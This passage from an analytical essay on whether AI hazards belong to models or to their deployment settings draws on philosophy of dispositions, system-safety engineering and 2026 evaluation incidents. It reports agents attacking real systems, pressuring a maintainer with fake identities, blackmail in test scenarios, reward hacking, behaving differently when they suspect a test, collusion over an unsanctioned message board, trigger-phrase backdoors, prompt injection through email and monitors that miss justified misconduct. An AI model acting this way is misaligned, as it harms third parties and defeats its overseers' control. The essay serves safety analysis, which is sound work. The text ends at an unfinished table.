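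A rare disaster could outweigh all of these. Suppose each session also carried a one in ten trillion chance that the model helps somebody kill a million people. At a billion sessions a day, this would happen about once in 27 years and average 100 deaths a day. No test could measure such a small probability directly, so an estimate would have to come from reasoning about what the model can do and what else an attacker would need. This is a good reason for evaluators to study capabilities even when they cannot list the contexts.

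### Glass, keys and poison

Philosophers call a property that shows itself only in certain circumstances a disposition, and their standard example is fragility. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) lists four marks of a disposition, taken from the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick. A fragile glass has a characteristic manifestation, breaking, which happens only when something triggers it, such as a blow. It is typically true that the glass would break if somebody dropped it. People can describe fragility as a disposition "to break when struck". A dangerous capability has the same marks, since a model that can explain how to make a poison would do so if somebody asked in the right way.

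Fragility seems to be intrinsic, meaning that it depends on the glass itself and not on its surroundings. Wrapping the glass in foam protects it without making it less fragile. If dangerous capabilities are also intrinsic, a model has them in every context. But McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. A key has the power to open a particular door, but it loses that power if the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself is unchanged.

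Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, disputes McKitrick's definition, partly because it conflicts with the intuition that an object would have its dispositions even if nothing else existed. Park notes that Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis all hold that every disposition is intrinsic. They could say that the key is still disposed to open any lock of a certain shape, and that the owner has merely removed the lock.

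Both sides could use an idea from Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions*, that dispositions can come in pairs. Two things can each be disposed to respond to the other's presence with a response they produce together, as a key and a lock do when they open a door. Similarly, a model may be disposed to produce instructions and a reader to follow them.

As with the glass, a model's ability to produce dangerous text is therefore close to intrinsic, since every exact copy of the model has it. But as with the key, its power to cause a loss depends on things outside it, such as a willing reader or a computer with an unrepaired flaw. If a program's maintainers repair a flaw, a model that could exploit it yesterday cannot do so today, even though its weights are the same. Defenders have no such option against a poison, because nearly every human body is vulnerable to it.

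The dispute about intrinsic properties therefore matters less than it seems to. Suppose a single key opened most of the doors in a city. Its power would be extrinsic in McKitrick's sense, and new locks would remove it. But if somebody stole the key, the police would warn the whole city without waiting to find out which house the thief had in mind. The objection holds wherever the matching locks are common, whether or not the danger is intrinsic.

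A model may keep a dangerous capability even when a safeguard stops it from showing. *Unfinkable dispositions* discusses a poison whose victim has an antidote ready. The poison keeps its disposition to kill, because the antidote only interferes with what happens after somebody swallows it. Similarly, a content filter outside a model leaves the model's capabilities in place. Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the model's weights, but a change of tense can defeat it, which suggests that it often leaves the capability in place too. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing dangerous material before training prevented models from developing dangerous capabilities, including knowledge about biological threats. The difference between blocking a capability and preventing it from developing matters once somebody can remove the safeguard, for example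 by downloading the weights and running them without the filter.

Whether a product with a working filter still contains the hazard depends partly on the system boundary. Song and colleagues observe that a filter for questions about bioweapons can count either as part of the system or as an external control on it. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting something as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation. By that rule, a filter that a company never switches off could belong to the model, but one that each customer configures could not. The rule is convenient for testers, but it would mislead anyone worried about theft, because a thief could take the weights without the filter.

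### Computers, tools and prompts

Defenders of the system-safety claim can point out that ordinary computers are general-purpose too. An office laptop can run any program, including ransomware, yet nobody lists it as a hazard. One difference is that somebody must supply the laptop with a program that contains the method of extortion, whereas a model's user can describe the result and leave the method to the model. An internet connection narrows this difference, because a criminal can download ransomware in minutes. But security companies may already recognise the downloaded program, while a capable model could write a new one for a particular victim.

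The comparison also supports the objection in one way. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used operating system, they publish a warning about that version without first listing the offices and hospitals that run it. Fritz (2025) writes in *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* that these models have become almost "operating system"-like because they can control the decisions and logic of a whole application. If it makes sense to attach a warning to an operating system, it probably makes sense to do the same for a model.

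A stronger reply is that many products lack the means to use a dangerous skill. The photo sorter in the example can output only four labels, so nobody can learn chemistry from it, whatever the model's capabilities. If products like this rose from 10 to 60 per cent of use, with the other contexts shrinking in proportion, *H* would fall from 0.90 to 0.40 without any change to the model. The claim about "nearly every context" therefore depends partly on how people currently build products, and a company can reduce hazards by giving its model fewer tools.

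However, affordances can change much faster than models. A company that connects its chatbot to email and payments makes a previously useless skill usable, though it may think of the change as just a new feature. An analyst who had recorded *h* = 0 for the old version would need to notice the change and know which skills it had exposed. A list of the model's latent capabilities would help with that, even if most of them were harmless in the original product.

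Others object that a model does nothing until somebody prompts it. That is true of weights on a disk, but a glass can be hazardous even though somebody has to drop it first, and prompting is the normal way to use a model. The prompt also need not come from the user. Fritz explains that current models do not separate data from instructions, so an assistant may follow instructions in a message it is supposed to summarise. Anyone who can email the assistant's owner may therefore be able to prompt it.

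Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that advanced AI could endanger the public even before deployment. A system under development might escape its test environment by manipulating staff or exploiting hardware, possibly without being very capable. Korzekwa's evidence includes the Morris worm of 1988, which had no capacity for high-level decisions but reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours. Korzekwa thinks that many proposals for regulating AI assume that a faulty system, like a car with a faulty brake line, is of little public concern until it is in use.

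The worm shows that software can spread without being intelligent, but a person wrote it to spread. Korzekwa's argument about AI also requires that a system would seek influence beyond its tests, a claim about propensity that would not follow from capability alone. If Korzekwa is right, the laboratory belongs on the list of contexts. Like any other deployment, it has staff, network connections and permissions, which developers can analyse as they would for a customer's product.

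### Whether only added risk counts

Some companies consider only marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as how much a model increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same comparison when they argued that models added little to the danger from pathogens. The definition of *h* above includes part of this idea by excluding hazards that already existed.

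The idea is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. If a company always compares its new model with the previous one, ten successive increases of 10 per cent will each look small, although together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. A similar problem arises if five companies release equivalent models in the same month. Each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing given the other four, even if criminals would be much worse off if none of the five existed. Comparing every model with a world without any models would avoid both problems, but that comparison gets harder every year because nobody can observe such a world.

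Added risk also depends on the user. An experienced chemist may gain nothing from instructions that would save a novice a year of mistakes. The tests that led companies to add safeguards in 2025 did not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices, which is a weaker finding than showing that they did. Considering marginal risk does not refute the premise that some latent capabilities could contribute to a serious loss, but it requires checking that premise for each skill and each kind of user, and specifying the user already means specifying part of the context.

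### One flaw in every copy

*H* and *R* both add up contexts one at a time, so neither can show whether many of them would fail together. Bengio and colleagues share Singhal's worry that one model's faults can reach every product built on it. Engineers call such a shared flaw a common cause. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields.

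The missing separation between data and instructions is a good example. Suppose an attacker discovers a sentence that reliably makes one model obey whatever comes after it. The result might be leaked email in an office assistant, a false payment in a purchasing system, or a distorted summary in a research tool. A safety engineer would describe these as three separate hazards and might give each a modest *H*ₖ, but they have the same cause. Although the loss depends on the context, a developer could prevent all three by repairing the model.

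A common cause of failure matters even if it leaves the average risk unchanged. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with software that fails on one day in 1,000. If they all use different software and the failures are independent, the software fails at about one hospital a day, and at ten or more on the same day only about once in nine million days. If they all use one model that always fails everywhere at once, the average is still one hospital a day, but the model fails at all 1,000 together roughly once every three years. On that day, no hospital can send its patients to a neighbour whose software is working.

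The engineer at any one hospital would measure the same failure rate in both cases, so even a careful analysis of each hospital by itself would miss the difference. This is probably the best reason to study a model as well as the contexts in which people use it, and it applies even to a model with no dangerous skills. It does not contradict Leveson, because an analyst could draw the system boundary around all 1,000 hospitals and treat their shared dependence as the hazard. But nobody designs that larger system, and Bengio and colleagues say that use across so many sectors makes it hard for developers and regulators to track everything a given model supports.

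Buying models from several developers may help less than it appears to. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may therefore share vulnerabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki also think that dependence on shared models could make failures correlated, but they insist that each step from a local failure to a wider catastrophe needs its own evidence. Hospitals that kept paper records and practised using them might get through such a failure without many deaths.

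A shared model also makes some flaws easier to fix. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer at once, although the change may disrupt products that relied on the old behaviour. If the developer has published the weights, each copy keeps the flaw until whoever runs it installs a new version.

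## Whether dangerous behaviour follows the model or the context

A flaw in a model can affect every product built on it only if the flaw appears in more than one kind of setting. Researchers can test for this by putting different models in the same setting, or one model in different settings. They can also change a model's training and then test it in a setting unlike the training. Studies of each kind appeared in 2025 and 2026, and several followed incidents in which AI agents attacked real computers or tried to deceive real people.

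### Different models in one setting

Models differ most sharply in skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and instructs models to break into them. It spent five months on its hardest range, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

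The network was the same, so the difference presumably came from the models. But the setting favoured the attacker. AISI had no defenders watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than it intended. It had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. The number of runs is also small, and a model with a success rate of only 78 per cent would still succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about one time in 20.

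The gap between models also depends on how hard the network is to attack. AISI had found earlier in the year that GPT-5.5, which is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, could complete one of its easier attack simulations from start to finish. All of these models might succeed on a weak enough network, but none could in a product that gives them no way to run commands. AISI has also shown that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear, so the computing budget is part of the context too.

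Zero Energy measures what a model can do when somebody asks it to attack. To learn what a model tends to do, testers need a setting where it could do harm nobody asked for. AISI created one by accident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. AISI had left the internet on so the models could download tools, and had again disabled the filters that block dangerous activity. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. People noticed the code and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

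Incidents occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). They also occurred in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, but in none of the 44 runs made by the other five models. This suggests that the model mattered, but the runs were not identical. In some, AISI's instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, which made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs where it had these faulty instructions. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking, but says some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

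AISI then made a fairer comparison, using 100 simulated scenarios that resemble the incident (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Each scenario starts the model partway through a security exercise, with a summary of the attempts that have already failed. A second model simulates realistic responses to the first one's actions, so nothing reaches the real internet. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had nothing to do with the exercise. In cases where a model stopped, they read its written reasoning to see why.

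| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
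| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These differences are large even though every model faced the same scenarios. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but OpenAI's attacked more with each release, so newer models are not safer in general.

The two zeros probably have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack to be wrong or out of bounds, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles. If the obstacles were lower, GPT-5.5 might attack while Opus 5.5 still would not. Counting attacks at one fixed level of difficulty cannot distinguish these cases. The models' reasoning helps, although a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. Zero attacks in the experiment also do not rule out rare ones. Opus 5.5 made 300 runs, and a model with a true attack rate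 of 1 per cent would get through 300 independent runs without an attack about one time in 20.

### When the model suspects a test

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic partly credits improved training for the newer Anthropic models' better results, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. In only 2 per cent of the runs that researchers checked for this, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested. Its successors did this much more often. If a model behaves well because it thinks somebody is checking, its good behaviour depends partly on the test setting and may not carry over to a customer's product.

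Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the responses to its commands as fabricated. The assumption that nobody real could get hurt may have made attacks more likely, in which case the 32 per cent figure overstates the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still treat such attacks as evidence of a fault, because the instructions did not allow them and because models sometimes mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. OpenAI found signs that a model took its surroundings to be simulated in 0.76 per cent of its own staff's coding traffic.

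An older experiment shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on whether it believes a situation is real. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in fewer than 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This is a correlation, since the model sorted the runs itself, but a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is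 at stake would be expected to show the opposite pattern.

The study is at least as much evidence about the setting as about the models, though it is often cited as evidence about models because so many of them misbehaved. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the misbehaviour almost disappeared. They had also written the scenario so that the model had few other ways to achieve its goals. Because nearly every model misbehaved in one setting and hardly any did in a milder one, a company can learn more from the study about which situations to avoid than about which model to buy.

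Other workplace tests have had better results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for sabotage while they worked as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and confirmed none. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The two results cannot be compared directly because the models and methods differ, but they do not support the idea that a model that cheats in one kind of work will do serious damage in every other kind.

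### One model in different settings

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They ran the continuation 25 times for each number of statements. They also asked the model directly about the situation, separately from the task.

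With about four added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it went on attacking, and it did so in every run with all 16 statements, so knowing the facts was evidently not enough to stop it. The researchers counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts.

The result of a further change to the same summary weakens this apparently strong evidence that the behaviour belongs to the model. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, the number of runs with an attack fell from 25 to 3. Three is still alarming given such a plain instruction, but the context had a large effect once it contained an order as well as facts. Every variant kept the unsolved task, the record of failure and the apparent internet access, so the replays do not show what Mythos 5 would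 do without those.

The gap between what the model said and what it did matters for anyone who tests components. An interview and a long technical task are different contexts, and a model's answers in the first are a poor guide to its conduct in the second. An interviewer who asked Mythos 5 only about the ethics of the attack would have been reassured. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed some gap of this kind, although for three of them it mostly disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether an attack would cause harm.

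Even a mild clarification changed GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, added one sentence to the instructions to tell the model that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Neither figure is typical, because the researchers used the ten scenarios that had most often led this model to misbehave in early testing, but the comparison is fair because both sets of runs used the same scenarios.

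They also noticed a weakness in the setup around the model. In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission at least once in 82 per cent of runs. No operator was there, and the software always sent the same automatic reply, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs, the model treated this as permission. In terms of Leveson's control loop, the feedback channel was broken, because the reply did not reflect any operator's decision. A person who replied "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. But having a person there to reply would have made no difference with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, which never asked, so the value of a safeguard in the context depends on the model.

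The most systematic work on how settings affect behaviour concerns cheating, which is less serious than attacking strangers but easier to study in large numbers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could stay honest by submitting correct code and failing that test, or by reporting that the test was wrong. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted agents that did so as cheats.

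Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they could not have been copying teammates. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. Without this further experiment, researchers might have concluded that working in a team caused the cheating. Researchers who change several parts of the context at once can easily credit the wrong one.

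Teammates did affect cheating later. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Showing them that the cheat had been rejected did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The models' weights did not change during any of this, so testing an agent alone would have shown a low rate of cheating and missed most of the problem. The model presumably contributed too, through a tendency to copy cheating that was there from the start but needed an example to trigger it.

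Google DeepMind saw something similar in a group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a gap in the automatic checker that let it replace an unproven claim with a trivial one. The platform copied every accepted proof into a shared library. Other agents looked there for good technique but found fraudulent proofs, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. A stricter checker, or a library reviewed by a person, would probably have contained the damage without any change to the model.

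### Changing the training

Developers use training to try to make models act as intended and stay within their limits, which AISI (2026) calls alignment. If training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour in unrelated settings, the model has learned something more general than a list of responses.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The training had evidently altered a broad propensity, which then appeared in conversations far from the training data.

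Two of their control experiments complicate this picture. In one, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code and not on the code alone. In the other, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent. Such a model would pass any test written without knowledge of the phrase. Its disposition is in the weights, but only the phrase in the context brings it out.

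Training a model on insecure code is artificial. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used methods closer to a developer's ordinary ones. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training, then tested it in chat, in situations that invited blackmail or data theft, and in a realistic coding job where it could sabotage safety research. As the model began to cheat successfully, its misalignment scores rose on all the evaluations. Failure First's summary of the paper lists cooperation with malicious people among the effects. Two of Anthropic's released models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misalignment on the same tests, so the result is a warning about this kind of training but does not describe every model that has had it.

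After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A simpler remedy, telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable, worked better. The model learned to cheat just as before, but most of the wider misalignment did not develop. As with the security class, the explanation changed how the model behaved in other settings but not what it did in training.

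Good behaviour can also carry over from one context to another. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems, and on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act, also helped. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its results in separate audits did not. A developer who looked only at the test score would have thought this method worked as well as the others.

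Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, also from Anthropic, that some training carries over. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a failure of this kind in Mythos 5. Its training may have taught it to recognise harmful acts when asked about them, but done less to stop it from committing them several hours into a difficult task. This remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the details of the training.

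These studies count against the view that danger lies only in the context, and against the view that a model simply has a good or bad character. Retraining a model on insecure code changed its answers about the future of humanity, but the effects of that training often appear in only some contexts. How widely a trained propensity generalises varies from case to case, and so far nobody can predict it without testing.

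### Agents that changed their own context

In all of these experiments, the researcher sets the context. Engineers likewise chose the rocket for the Ariane reference software, and the software had no way to change that choice. Agents with tools, however, can alter their own context by opening channels that nobody meant to give them.

The clearest example is an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, during which agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an independent evaluator, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents'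 main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

A hazard analysis of one isolated agent would have been accurate for the system that OpenAI thought it was running. The actual system contained hundreds of agents that shared information and had access to another company's computers. This supports Leveson's claim that the danger lay in interactions, but it also makes her advice harder to follow, because the agents had changed the system boundary that an analyst would have used. AISI saw this on a smaller scale when one agent left public messages offering to work with others on its challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

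Cooperative AI's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives a reason for caution about treating the message board as a larger version of Vaid's experiments, with bad behaviour spreading from agent to agent. An agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read the messages may have been the ones most inclined to act on them anyway. Vaid could control which agents saw a cheat, but in the incident that depended on what the agents were already doing. The investigation shows that the behaviour spread, but it cannot show how many agents would have behaved well without the board.

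The context can also differ from the plan for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. An attack that would have been correct in the intended setting was an intrusion in the real one, much as the command to leave the tank's valve open is right for a tank at 6 bar. The models are still partly responsible, because there is evidence when a network is real, and a careful agent would have weighed it.

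### Dividing the result between model and context

The replays of the July incident show why dangerous behaviour cannot be split into a percentage due to the model and a percentage due to the context. The table below gives the number of runs, out of 25, in which each of two models continued the attack. AISI does not report the last entry, but zero is a reasonable assumption because Opus 5.5 did not attack even without the ban.

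| | 16 statements that the target was real | The same statements and an explicit ban |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 (assumed) |

Suppose an evaluator moves from Mythos 5 without a ban to Opus 5.5 with one. Replacing the model first cuts attacks from 100 per cent to zero, so the model gets all of the credit. Adding the ban first cuts attacks from 100 to 12 per cent, and replacing the model removes only the last 12 points, so the context gets 88 per cent of the credit. Averaging the two orders gives 56 per cent to the model and 44 per cent to the ban, but that split holds only for these two models and this ban. It would be different with Opus 5 in place of Opus 5.5, or with a weaker instruction in place of the ban.

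The designs are still informative about narrower questions. A company choosing between models for a known job can learn a lot from a comparison like AISI's if the test resembles the job. A company that already has a model can learn from the replays which instructions and permissions to change. Anthropic took roughly this approach in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which attributes its own incidents and AISI's to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It does not weigh these causes against each other, and did not need to, because either better containment or a better model could have prevented the attacks.

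### Why laboratories cannot count hazardous settings

*H*(*m*) is close to 1 if a model brings hazards into nearly every context, and that depends on how people use it. The experiments measure *p*(*c*, *x*), the probability of a bad outcome for a given model in a given setting, but not *w*(*x*), the share of use in each setting, because the researchers chose the settings themselves.

AISI's instructions for generating its 100 scenarios also included guidance on what kinds of situation would draw out the behaviour. This is sensible, since a test in which nothing goes wrong teaches very little, but it means the 60 per cent figure for Mythos 5 is an average over situations chosen for their danger. The experiment doesn't show how often real sessions resemble those scenarios. If one in 10,000 did, the model would attempt an attack of this kind in about six sessions out of every 100,000. If only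 one in 100 million did, the figure would be six in a billion.

Counts of real incidents have the same problem. In the July incident, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations where it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. That search found four incidents and no others as severe, or one in 120 million. The highest rate is about ten million times the lowest, mainly because the collections contain different proportions of runs in which the model had the tools, incentive and opportunity to do harm. None of the collections is a representative sample of customer use.

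Better information about how people use agents would help. AISI has analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents to learn what kinds of task the agents perform. A list of tools shows what people are making it possible for agents to do, but not how often anyone uses the tools or leaves an agent unsupervised for two days with an impossible task.

Records of actual sessions would come closer to measuring *w*(*x*), but someone has to identify the dangerous ones. Companies mostly use other models to read the transcripts and flag misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents, because the model's written reasoning justified its actions on the grounds that the target was simulated. Any count that relies on such monitors will be lowest for the models that are best at producing justifications for their misconduct.

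## Analysing a model whose use is not fixed

Engineers sometimes have to approve a component before there are any records of how people use it. Suppliers to car makers often have this problem, because they may design a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets them treat such a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about the car, such as what the part will do and how the rest of the vehicle will respond if it fails, and analyses the part as though they were true. The car maker that buys the part has to check that the assumptions hold in its design. If one does not, someone must change the car or the part, or repeat the analysis.

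This procedure is compatible with the system-safety claim because the supplier concludes only that the part would be safe in any car that meets the stated assumptions. In principle, an AI developer could publish a similar list of assumptions with each model and leave its customers to check them.

### A motor without a car

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, by John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, gives reason to doubt that the compromise works well even for hardware. One of the three advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A buyer might fit four motors, one at each wheel, or three, with one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. Others might drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one at each rear wheel. In the York engineers' experience, dealing with this variety is more complex than analysing one actual design.

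The same failure matters more in some layouts than in others. If a single motor on the rear axle stops, the car loses power evenly, but if one of two rear motors stops, the other keeps pushing on its own side and may turn the car. The supplier could assume that the car will immediately cut power to the second motor, but that assumption doesn't apply to a car with one motor, and a car with four might do better to share the load among the other three.

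The motor has four layouts, but a general-purpose model can have far more. If its customers make only 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether the model can send email, remember earlier sessions or act without approval, they can create 2²⁰ different products, or just over a million, even before differences between users are considered. A developer could shorten the analysis by making stronger assumptions, such as that a qualified person will check every answer before anyone acts on it. But a company that leaves a coding agent running overnight breaks that assumption, and so do many others. The car industry also relies on buyers having safety engineers who can check the list of assumptions, and a florist who uses a chatbot has no such engineers.

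The component may also change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many products depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. A car maker can keep buying the version of the motor that it checked, but a customer that rents a model may be unable to keep using the version it checked.

### Capabilities as "particular risks"

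*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* likens testing an AI model to analysing a part out of context, since both examine a component before its use is fixed. But traditional engineers trace how faults lead to hazards, using methods that need a design to work on. Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard and works back to its possible causes, while failure modes and effects analysis starts from the ways each part can fail and works forward. People who evaluate general-purpose models instead measure what a model can do, and its developer retrains it or adds safeguards if the results are worrying.

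The York engineers write that the dangerous capabilities these evaluators look for are perhaps best thought of as "particular risks", and that they are not hazards or failure modes, the traditional categories. Google DeepMind's list of such capabilities included carrying out automated cyberattacks and acquiring resources to run extra copies of the model. The standard example of a particular risk is an aircraft engine that bursts. The fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at the same time, so the damage spreads across systems that engineers might otherwise analyse separately. A model's ability to run copies of itself could likewise contribute to many different harms. It could also be harmless, if the copies only draw pictures of cats, or useful, if they search for signs of cancer.

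The comparison shows how far the effects of one capability can spread. Aircraft designers, however, know where the engine is and which pipes its fragments could reach, so they can route the pipes apart. Nobody has a comparable drawing of all the products that contain a model.

The terminology is also unsettled. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a "hazardous event", although Habli also co-wrote the earlier paper. The 2026 paper defines a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. A capability is not an event, and a model could have one for years without anything happening. The term "particular risk" has a milder version of the same problem, since an engine bursting is also an event.

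The most useful proposal from York is that model developers could tell the engineers who build products about general ways in which models depart from what people intended. Tests might show, for example, that models perform worse when conditions differ from those in training. An engineer working on a self-driving car could then ask whether German road signs differ from French ones in size or meaning, and whether the difference would make the car steer badly. Tests of the model alone would not show that the car was safe, but they would help the engineer work out what to ask.

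### Four steps for an agent that pays invoices

STPA, the hazard-analysis method built on STAMP, begins with a particular system, so an analyst must first choose a use for the model. For example, a company might let a general-purpose model read its email and pay its suppliers.

The first step is to list the losses, draw the system boundary and identify the hazards. One loss is that the company pays money to a fraudster. The system consists of the company's staff, the agent and the payment software, while the bank and the people who send the emails are outside it. One hazard is that the company has committed itself to paying an account that no employee has verified, which in the worst case belongs to a fraudster. The corresponding safety constraint is that the company must not commit itself to paying an unverified account.

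The second step is to draw the control structure. The finance manager gives the agent instructions and a spending limit. The agent sends payment orders to the payment software, which instructs the bank. Feedback travels the other way, as the software confirms each payment and the agent sends the manager a daily summary. The agent also reads the incoming invoices and emails.

In the third step, the analyst looks for conditions in which each command would be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts for this, which the table applies to the agent's command to pay an invoice.

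| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
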